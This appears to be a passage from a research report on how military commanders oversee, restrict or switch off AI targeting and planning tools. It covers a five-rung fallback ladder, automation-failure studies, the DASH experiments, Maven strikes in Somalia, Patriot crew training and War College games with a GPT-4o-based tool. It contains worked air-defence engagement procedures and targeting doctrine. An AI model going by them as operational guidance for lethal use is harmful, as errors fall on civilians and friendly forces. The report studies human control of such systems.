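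She can also set a rule for lost contact, such as "If you can't reach me for five minutes, you may fire on launchers east of the river, but still not on the bridge." The commander in Hepworth and colleagues' story told the vehicle to send him a recommendation but not what to do if it couldn't, so it gave itself more freedom. This was fairly safe for a detour, because the vehicle could still turn back. In an armed machine, the same rule would let an enemy widen the machine's authority by jamming the radio. But if the rule narrows authority when contact is lost, the enemy can stop the guns from firing by jamming the radio. The commander therefore has to decide, for each irreversible action, which of these would help the enemy more.

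## Reducing or withdrawing the machine's role

Moving a decision from one officer to another achieves little if both rely on software that has gone wrong. Fallback, the last of the commander's five measures, reduces the machine's role. She can apply it to a single function. At the river, for example, she could stop the software from ranking targets but leave the air defences automatic, because her crews might not be able to engage a missile by hand in time.

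### The fallback ladder

A machine's role can sit on any of five rungs:

| Rung | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts unless stopped | Finds a target and fires | Watch, and intervene in time |
| 2. Acts only when approved | Prepares the shot, and fires once someone approves | Approve or refuse each shot |
| 3. Recommends | Ranks targets and proposes weapons | Choose, and give the orders |
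| 4. Only displays data | Shows images, tracks and reports | Interpret, choose and give the orders |
| 5. Switched off | Nothing | Everything, using other sources |

Switching a Patriot battery from automatic to semi-automatic mode, for instance, moves it from the first rung to the second.

A hold suspends an action but leaves the machine's role unchanged. If the software ranks the launcher on the bridge first for a bad reason, it will still rank it first when the commander lifts her hold on firing at the bridge. Fallback lets the guns keep firing while people choose the targets.

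How far to reduce the machine's role depends on where the fault is. If the software identifies vehicles correctly but ranks them badly, the staff have to remove the ranking from the screen, which the third rung doesn't do. If it mistakes lorries for launchers, they also have to remove its labels and look at the raw images.

A machine that only points things out can still lead to an attack. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

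### What a staff needs before it steps down

The first requirement is current data from outside the system. Once the staff switch the software off, the data they last copied from it starts to go out of date. A company moving at 20 kilometres an hour is five kilometres from its plotted position after 15 minutes. The brigade therefore needs its own up-to-date copy of the no-strike list and another way to learn where its units are, such as position reports by radio.

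The staff also need to practise their manual skills. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Operators have to take over when the machine can't handle a situation, often when the work is hardest, and they may have had little recent practice.

Manual work usually takes more people. If the brigade's six reviewers needed 30 minutes per target by hand instead of 10 with software, they could review only 12 targets an hour instead of 36, and the brigade would need 18 reviewers to keep up. The extra reviewers may no longer be there, just as most of Central Command's civilian-harm team was gone before Minab.

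Finally, everyone has to know who orders the change, who takes over each function, and when. The people taking over need a list of what the machine has already started or changed. For example, an AI agent might have sent a drone north and removed three vehicles from the target list, and switching the agent off reverses neither action. The commander should also set a condition for giving a function back to the machine, such as correct answers on a set of cases the staff have already worked out.

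### What happens when people take over

Research on people taking over from automation predates current AI. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that gives specialised advice, and then had it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people who only watch a machine solve a problem don't build the same understanding as people who solve it themselves.

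Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people do a simulated control task at various levels of automation, which failed several times. In normal conditions, people gained most from having the machine carry out actions. But when the automation failed, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. People and machines also did worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone, which is a reason for caution about the third rung.

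Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled data from 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and performance after the automation failed. These harms were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

That boundary lies roughly between the third and fourth rungs of the ladder. A staff that steps down from the second rung to the third may therefore regain less awareness than the commander hopes, because the machine still proposes what to do. This also means that officers who have spent weeks approving recommendations are poorly prepared for the machine to be switched off suddenly.

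These experiments measured performance on fairly simple tasks, so their results may not carry over to a headquarters. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning had reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they regard the behaviour of such systems as essentially unpredictable. Their doubts are a good reason not to apply laboratory effect sizes to a headquarters. The mechanism is still plausible there, as officers can also lose track of a situation that software is handling for them.

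An experiment closer to weapons work supports partial automation. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) compared manual operation with partial and full automation in a pilot's task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Manual operation produced more tracking error than either automated condition, and people responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. For performance rather than ethical reasons, the study recommends that pilots keep control of weapon release.

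Adaptive automation changes the machine's role during a task, according to the operator's workload or performance. American military researchers have studied it for fighter cockpits, where the machine could take over some tasks when the pilot is busy and return them later. In simulated air traffic control, people adapted better to changes in the automation of information gathering or action than to changes in the automation of analysis and decision-making. Target ranking, which a commander may most want to take back, is analytical work, so this change may be harder to adapt to. In the same research, adaptive automation still did better than completely manual control.

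Air traffic control resembles air defence in some ways, but controllers don't face an enemy trying to deceive them. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a military staff loses a current AI planning tool halfway through an operation, so we don't know how much difficulty the staff of an AI-enabled headquarters would have taking over the tool's work.

### What the staff lose: the DASH experiments

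The best-known figures on what AI adds to military planning come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. In each, software developers and military operators worked together on simulated battle-management problems. Elizabeth Frost, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that the first experiment reduced average decision time sevenfold, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*.

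In the second, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people, according to the Department of War (the Department of Defense's secondary title since September 2025). Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. In one case, the department says, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid plans, and no staff could check the whole batch in an hour.

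#### How the Air Force compared people and machines

In the third experiment, in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators to generate courses of action, such as a plan to move aircraft to another base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account of the results. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the series, said that machine recommendations were "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. People typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool scored 97% for "viability and tactical validity", while only 48% of the options people produced were viable and valid.

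Henley doesn't explain who judged validity or by what criteria. A valid plan might be one that experienced planners would have carried out, or merely one that broke no rule about fuel, range or timing. The second standard is much easier for software to meet. The 97% is also only the best tool's result, while the 48% seems to describe the human participants as a whole. A headquarters using one of the other tools can't assume it would do as well.

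Ohlund added several caveats in an interview reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants stressful problems outside their normal training and an hour to solve them. They were mostly used to air operations, and one junior airman had no experience with electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data.

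People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, including the commander's intent. People forgot or misremembered parts of this material under pressure, but the best tools didn't. However, the company with the top score had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. In a real crisis, somebody would have to do that work while the situation was changing. Organisers also had to add the effects of weather by hand.

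Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps his team counts in producing an executable plan. Edwards (2026) reports in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* that the Air Force has continued the work and spent two weeks in June 2026 testing how tools from the series fit together.

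#### What the results mean for fallback

The experiment shows roughly what a staff loses when it faces an unfamiliar problem without a working tool. A practised staff doing familiar work would probably lose less. The organisers also reported no hallucinations, so they compared people with software that was apparently working well. A commander would normally consider fallback because she suspects her software is working badly.

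Even so, the difference between 19 minutes and about two is too large to dismiss, and some commanders believe AI has already saved equipment in combat. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, Seck (2026) reports that claim from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Conley was speaking about his own command, so his judgment isn't independent, but a commander who switches off such a tool has to consider the risk of losing aircraft.

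### What Somalia can and can't show

Another argument for keeping AI is that it protects civilians, but Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017, found no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm. Palantir made the argument when asked about the analysis by Airwars and The Intercept, which published it together in November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The deaths per strike below follow from them.

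| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, which accounts for the other 19 deaths.

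Other changes could explain both increases. Earlier in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. In an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, Amnesty International dates the surge in strikes to April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. Amnesty counted 34 strikes between the designation and the end of the year. Its count may not match Airwars's, but it suggests that around half of the 64 "before" strikes took place under the looser rules.

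The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with the rest. Casualty counts are also disputed. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, whereas US forces had confirmed five.

The technology has changed too. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

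The comparison therefore does not support the claim that AI protected civilians in Somalia, but it also does not show that Maven caused more deaths or that removing it would have saved anyone. It does show why a commander should consider a machine's accuracy separately from the number of actions it makes possible. If she is worried about the number of strikes, she can cap it directly and keep whatever help the software gives with checking.

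### A brigade that kept some decisions with people

A commander can also decide before an operation which functions the machine will never perform. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie described such an arrangement in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute. They served on the staff of the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana.

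The brigade used AI mainly for paperwork. Once, the lead planner talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had produced a draft order in the correct format. Other tools extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order, built timelines, and suggested awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main effort broke through 30 minutes early. The staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each.

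People set the commander's intent, chose the decisive operation, authorised fires, accepted risk and signed the orders. The planners also worked out courses of action by hand, at the map with the commander.

The AI tools made mistakes that could have killed people. They gave units the wrong designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), invented control measures that weren't in the original order, and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains say that section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated. But nobody knows how many errors the chiefs missed, and the captains were judging a system they had helped to introduce. They had no comparison brigade, and they worked with a reliable connection and no classified data. They accept that an enemy could cut that connection, and warn against a staff becoming so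 dependent on its tools that it can't plan without them.

The DASH tools generated courses of action, a job this brigade kept for people. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the brigade's planners had trained for their work and had most of a day to do it, while the DASH participants had an hour and unfamiliar problems. Machine-generated options are probably most useful to a staff working outside its experience. But that staff is also the least able to recognise a bad option, so the commander may need to bring in a specialist to check the options before she relies on them.

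### Is manual working the safe default?

When in doubt, commanders have good reasons to prefer manual work. People can usually explain how they reached a conclusion, and when they work manually they have no machine recommendation to defer to. They also work more slowly, so they may discover a mistake before repeating it many times.

But people make serious mistakes even when the machine isn't at fault. The crew of the Vincennes believed an airliner was descending when their system showed it climbing. At Minab, staff reviewed the building several times without correcting a record that people maintained largely by hand. If a ballistic missile is a minute away, slow manual work may be more dangerous than a system that sometimes fails.

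A simple calculation shows when stepping down improves accuracy. Suppose a staff is deciding which vehicles near the river are launchers, and the commander suspects that the software's data feed is corrupt. The percentages are invented:

| How the staff work | Correct with a good feed | Correct with a corrupt feed |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 95% | 50% |
| By hand, practised, using other data | 85% | 85% |
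| By hand, out of practice, using other data | 60% | 60% |
| By hand, practised, using the same feed | 85% | 45% |

If *p* is the chance that the feed is corrupt, staff using the software are right 95 − 45*p* percent of the time. Practised staff working from other data without the software do better when *p* is above about 22%. Staff who are out of practice do better only above 78%, so for them a 50% chance of corruption isn't enough to justify switching the software off. Time lost in the changeover raises both thresholds.

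Staff who work by hand never do better than the software if they use the same feed, even when that feed is certainly corrupt. Removing Maven from the Minab planning would have left people with the same outdated entry for the school, though they might have reached fewer targets. A commander who suspects the data should therefore find another source before giving up the software. If she can't find one, putting the affected targets on hold will protect her better than returning to manual work.

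## Choosing, combining and rehearsing the measures

Each of the five measures corrects only some causes of incoherence, so a commander has to choose a measure that fits the cause, even when another would be easier to order.

### Matching the measure to the cause

The following table is this report's own synthesis of the evidence on each measure, with some inference. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

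| What has gone wrong | A quick way to check | First measure | What it usually needs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are pursuing different purposes | Ask two units why they are doing their tasks | Restate the intent | A fragmentary order, if the tasks conflict |
| Human and machine readings conflict | Ask for the track number and the current value | Reconciliation | A hold on that object |
| The staff have more decisions than they can check | Ask how many are waiting and how long the last one took | Slow the tempo | An order of priority for the queue |
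| The person deciding lacks the facts that someone else has | Ask who can see the object | Move the authority | The current intent, told to the new holder |
| The machine is unreliable | Run a case with a known answer | Fallback | Other data, and a slower tempo |

The second column matters because one sign can have several causes. Suppose the artillery at the river keeps shelling a road that the relief column needs, and the commander asks the battery why. If the battery answers "to cut off the enemy's retreat", that means it is working to an old purpose. If it answers "enemy lorries", that suggests it has mistaken the relief column for the enemy. If it answers "it was next on the list", the staff are probably approving targets faster than they can think about them.

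The commander may not have time to find the cause. If waiting would do little harm, a narrow hold is the best first choice, because it prevents the irreversible action whatever the reason for it. When delay is dangerous, as with an incoming missile, she has to rely on rules she set earlier.

The table has no row for a false belief that everybody shares, as at Minab, because correcting one takes evidence from outside the headquarters.

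### How the measures affect one another

Some measures work much better in a particular order. Commanders should order a hold before reconciliation, so that nobody fires during the comparison. They should restate their intent before delegating, because an officer given new authority will otherwise use it to pursue the old intent.

Reconciliation should usually come before fallback as well, because switching the software off removes one of the two readings the staff want to compare. But if a machine is about to act by itself on a doubtful reading, they should stop it first.

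Fallback adds work, so the commander should usually lower the tempo at the same time. Moving authority to a higher commander during a hold can waste the time gained if that commander needs most of it to catch up.

The riskiest combination is changing who decides and what the machine does at the same time. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, an order to ready the launchers had an effect that the person who gave it didn't expect, because the batteries were in automatic mode. Changing both at once can leave crews unsure of their own role and of the system's mode, and Patriot crews seem to regard such confusion as a serious danger. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators ranked eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. Insufficient understanding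 of one's own role came third, with an average of 5.1, and poor awareness of the system's current mode came fifth, with 4.3.

Two changes are also harder to communicate than one. Suppose six crews need to know about a change, and each message has a 90% chance of reaching each crew in time. With one change, the chance that all six know the current arrangement is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With two changes sent separately, it falls to 0.81⁶, or 28%. Announcing both in one message would avoid part of this drop, but each crew would still have to work out what the changes mean together. If the commander can wait, she should make one change, hear the crews confirm it, and then make the other.

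### A drone attack with 12 minutes to decide

Suppose a headquarters is defending a fuel depot against drones. Its software combines radar and camera data, labels each track and proposes shots for an engagement officer to approve. At 14:00 the software labels six tracks as hostile. They are 28 kilometres east of the depot, approaching at two kilometres a minute.

The interceptors have a range of 16 kilometres, so the officer plans to fire at all six tracks at 14:06. Nobody can recall an interceptor after launch. The crews can wait until 14:12 at the latest, when the drones will be four kilometres away, and still have time for a second shot at any they miss.

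Two of the six tracks are the headquarters' own reconnaissance drones returning home. The software has lost the feed that reports their positions, and nobody has noticed.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The software labels all six tracks hostile |
| 14:02 | The reconnaissance officer says that two of his drones are due back from the east, but the display shows no friendly drones there |
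| 14:03 | The commander asks which tracks are in the return corridor, hears that tracks 5 and 6 are, and orders a hold on those two until 14:12 |
| 14:04 | The crews confirm the hold |
| 14:05 | The drone pilots read out their aircraft's positions, which match tracks 5 and 6 |
| 14:06 | The crews fire at tracks 1 to 4 |
| 14:07 | The pilots turn their drones north, and tracks 5 and 6 turn north too |
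| 14:08 | The staff mark both tracks as friendly, and the commander forbids fire at them until they land |
| 14:15 | With the attack over, she stops the software from ranking tracks in the corridor until the feed works again |

The sign here is that two accounts of the same airspace are incompatible. Everyone agrees on the purpose, and six tracks are few enough to check, so the commander chooses reconciliation and orders a hold while it is done.

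Noticing the problem takes two minutes, deciding takes one, and relaying and carrying out the order takes another. The hold therefore takes effect after four minutes, two minutes before the last recall point for the planned shots. It moves that point for tracks 5 and 6 from 14:06 to 14:12. The comparison ends at 14:08, four minutes before the new recall point.

The turn at 14:07 is the most useful part of the comparison. The positions could also match if an enemy drone were flying close to a friendly one, but an enemy drone is unlikely to turn just as the friendly drone's pilot moves his controls.

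Holding fire on all six tracks would have been simpler to order, but it would have given the crews less time to shoot at the four real attackers. She also leaves the software's mode alone until the attack is over, because a change at 14:05 would have reached crews who were about to fire.

If the pilots hadn't answered by 14:12, the crews would have fired at tracks 5 and 6. The commander had set that rule beforehand because losing two unmanned drones would do much less harm than losing the depot. If the aircraft had carried people, she might well have had the crews hold fire.

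### The same attack with 90 seconds

Now suppose the six tracks appear from behind a ridge only seven kilometres from the depot. They are already within range, and they reach the four-kilometre line in 90 seconds. The crews can fire 20 seconds after the alarm.

The commander's earlier hold took four minutes to come into effect. Even if the reconnaissance officer speaks up immediately, deciding and relaying take another two, so no order she thinks of now can arrive in time. She can rely only on actions that people already know they have to take:

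- Crews may fire at once at any hostile track outside the return corridor.
- They wait before firing at a track inside it, for at most 90 seconds after the alarm.
- When the alarm sounds, drone pilots turn their aircraft north without waiting for an order.
- At 90 seconds, the crews fire at any track in the corridor that is still heading for the depot.

At second 15 the pilots begin to turn. At second 20 the crews fire at tracks 1 to 4. By second 40 the radar shows tracks 5 and 6 heading north, and the crews do not fire at them. The commander has said nothing during this time because she decided days earlier how long the crews could safely wait.

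An enemy who learns the rule gains little, because a hostile drone that copies the turn flies away from the depot, and the crews can fire if it turns back.

The rules can fail in other ways. If jamming cuts the link to the friendly drones, they will fly straight on and the crews will shoot them down. If the software has put a friendly drone outside the corridor by mistake, the crews will fire on it without waiting. A pilot who spends a minute wondering whether the alarm is real will also lose his aircraft, though rehearsal can reduce this last risk.

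### Why rehearsal might help

People under time pressure rarely list their options and score them. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, use Gary Klein's account of how experts decide. The situation produces cues that fit a pattern the expert has seen before, and the pattern brings to mind an action that worked. The expert quickly imagines how that action would play out, then takes it or considers another. A drone pilot who has heard the alarm 20 times in training can respond this way, but reading the rule alone would not give the pilot a pattern to match.

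Military experiments support parts of this. The Navy's TADMUS programme developed displays and a critical-thinking course, and it also trained teams to change how they coordinate as their workload rises. Team members can ask one another for information in quiet periods, but when they are busy they do better if each person passes on what the others will need without being asked, as the reconnaissance officer did at 14:02. Researchers tested such training on 60 officers in a networked simulation. The programme's reviews credit its training and displays with better team performance, but they were written by people who worked on the programme.

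Debriefs also seem to help. In an experiment with 25 US Navy command-and-control teams, those that reviewed their own work against an expert model of teamwork developed more accurate ideas of how a team should operate. These ideas should help a crew in trouble, but the result does not show that the crew would recover.

The experiment closest to the commander's problem disrupted some teams during training. *Training adaptive teams* compared three kinds of training in 26 teams, each of which flew nine simulated drone missions. Some teams learned set procedures, and in others, members learned one another's jobs. The rest had perturbation training, in which trainers restricted how members could interact so that they had to find new ways to coordinate. Three of the missions tested how teams adapted to new situations, and the teams with perturbation training significantly outperformed the others.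 A headquarters could copy the method by cutting its usual radio net halfway through an exercise.

Stress-exposure training, in which people learn about stress and then practise under it, has a weaker connection to headquarters work. One Army field experiment compared how four squads that received the training and four that didn't treated combat casualties. The experiment was too small, and its task too different from headquarters work, to establish whether officers would remember to ask for a track number under fire.

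Staff turnover also disrupts teams that have learned to work together. Hawley and Mares cite Army aviation research in which training in crew coordination worked as well as keeping the same crew together. If this holds for a headquarters, teaching everyone the same way to announce a hold or a handover might partly compensate for turnover.

### Patriot crew training after 2003

The Army's Patriot missile units are the best-documented case of a force trying to solve a known automation problem through training. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team recommended that the Army rethink the operators' role and develop more expert crews. An Army board of inquiry had already criticised the emphasis on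 rote drills and considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

#### Two kinds of expertise

Hawley and Mares divide the training into two stages. Crews first acquire routine expertise, which lets them handle situations that are what they appear to be. They then develop adaptive expertise by working through confusing scenarios that contain surprises. After each scenario, instructors have to explain why a decision was right or wrong. Trainees stop learning much from a scenario after about three uses, because they recognise it and start to game it.

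They argue that rehearsing the accidents of 2003 is not enough, because those accidents are examples of a wider class. A crew that has learned to look for a Tornado descending towards Kuwait may still miss a different kind of false track.

They also thought the Army allowed far too little time. In the battalion they examined, crews had to reach the certification standard for operations within 180 days of arrival and the advanced standard within 270. Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before it fully certified a Patriot tactical control officer. American en route air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months. People interviewed for the project called the American operational certificate a "learners permit".

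These comparisons show that other organisations take longer, but not how many mistakes the extra months prevent. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of error rates for American and Israeli crews.

#### What the tests found

In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software along with a larger command team called a Fire Coordination Center. The Army was considering this team, which resembled the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, as a replacement for the two people in a van who controlled the engagement. A larger team might understand the situation better, but its members need time to talk. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put it at about a minute. Either way, a larger team would have to share its information before the track appeared.

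Crews completed their training events without reaching the intended standard, and during the test they still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. Conditions that had contributed to the accidents of 2003, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, also recurred. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test wasn't a fair trial of the new software or the larger team.

According to Hawley, by 2017 the Army had accepted that the system is sometimes wrong and had added oversight of decisions to fire. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews to query the system about how it had classified a track. But the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

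Hawley and Mares had predicted this pattern for crews who practise known accidents without learning to handle new ones. But Hawley was assessing a programme that had ignored part of his advice, and he gives no counts that would show whether the mistakes had become rarer.

#### A trainer for judgment

*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a laptop program designed to teach judgment. Soldiers work through five modules of increasing difficulty. They see a series of radar pictures, choose what to do, and mark the facts that influenced them. The program scores their answers by how closely they match a panel of experts' answers.

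Twenty soldiers tried it in a single session, which took about two and a quarter hours on average. They scored 76% on the first module, 64% on the second, and between 42% and 53% on the three hardest. Afterwards they rated their skills significantly higher in six of 11 areas, such as setting priorities and anticipating what an aircraft would do. Their average rating for dealing with misclassified tracks rose from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 7, but this increase was not significant.

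The study had no control group, and nobody tested the soldiers later on a real or simulated Patriot, so it shows little more than that they found the training useful. Their answers to its background questions may be more revealing. Thirteen years after the shootdowns, only six of the 20 said their training had always required them to counter misclassified tracks, and three said it never had.

Some soldiers disagreed with the experts. Two became visibly frustrated after giving low priority to a swarm of Harpy drones, an unfamiliar threat that the experts considered far more serious. Others said their unit's procedures called for different answers. An instructor could use such disagreements to reveal assumptions that a commander needs to know about before an attack.

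#### Drills and preset actions

Hawley and Mares say that crew drills are unsuitable for training people to fight an air battle because they encourage automatic, unthinking responses. The 90-second attack on the depot seems to require that kind of response.

I think commanders can reconcile the two by drilling the same action in different situations. The pilots should practise the turn until it takes no thought, and the crews should practise waiting. The scenarios should include a friendly drone that can't turn, an enemy in the corridor, and an attack in which the alarm is false. This teaches the crews when the rule applies as well as how to carry it out. In some scenarios, following the rule should do harm, so that the crews report the weakness before an enemy finds it.

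Training should also cover how the machine works. The Patriot personnel whom Drzymala and colleagues questioned ranked an incomplete understanding of the system as the most damaging of the eight problems, with an average of 6.9 out of 8. They ranked automation bias near the bottom, at 3.0, though the warrant officers, the technical specialists, worried about it more than the others. The groups were too small for a proper comparison, but the difference is a reason not to rely on a crew's own opinion of whether it trusts the machine too much.

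### War games with AI staff tools

Recent exercises give limited evidence of how staffs behave when a language model gives them a bad plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game about operations in the Pacific, held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as they allowed its use, the players asked Donovan for a solution.

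The machine's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players built on it and did not realise it was flawed until 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

As for the timing condition, noticing took longer than the entire 12-minute drone attack, and the player's reply then risked slowing the decision. Reconciliation could have helped at the start. If the players had first listed their resources, they could have checked the plan against that list in a few minutes.

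In a second exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists proposed a policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and Donovan didn't prompt them to consider it. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed the omission.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models are by design unable to reason about situations without precedent. One exercise with an older model can't support such a broad claim, especially since the students also missed Taiwan. The exercise looks more like another case of a shared source, because the students and the software worked from the same scenario.

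Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people think about a problem before consulting the model, and that staffs "break" models in training before using them to plan real operations. They call their evidence anecdotal, and the War College is expanding its use of AI in games to explore these first findings.

Apparently no one planted the flaw in the July plan, so the game was not a controlled test of recovery. The errors that staff caught in the brigade's exercise in Louisiana also seem to have been unplanned, and the published accounts of the Air Force's DASH experiments describe no deliberate failure. These exercises therefore can't show which of the five measures works best once an AI staff tool has gone wrong.

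A planted failure would provide much better evidence. For example, organisers could feed the software a no-strike list that is a month out of date, without telling the staff. They would know when the error began, so they could time how long the staff took to notice it, decide what to do and stop the affected strikes. They could also measure how much rehearsal helped by having only some teams rehearse a hold beforehand. They would need to include runs with no fault, because a staff that expects sabotage may recover quickly by distrusting everything.
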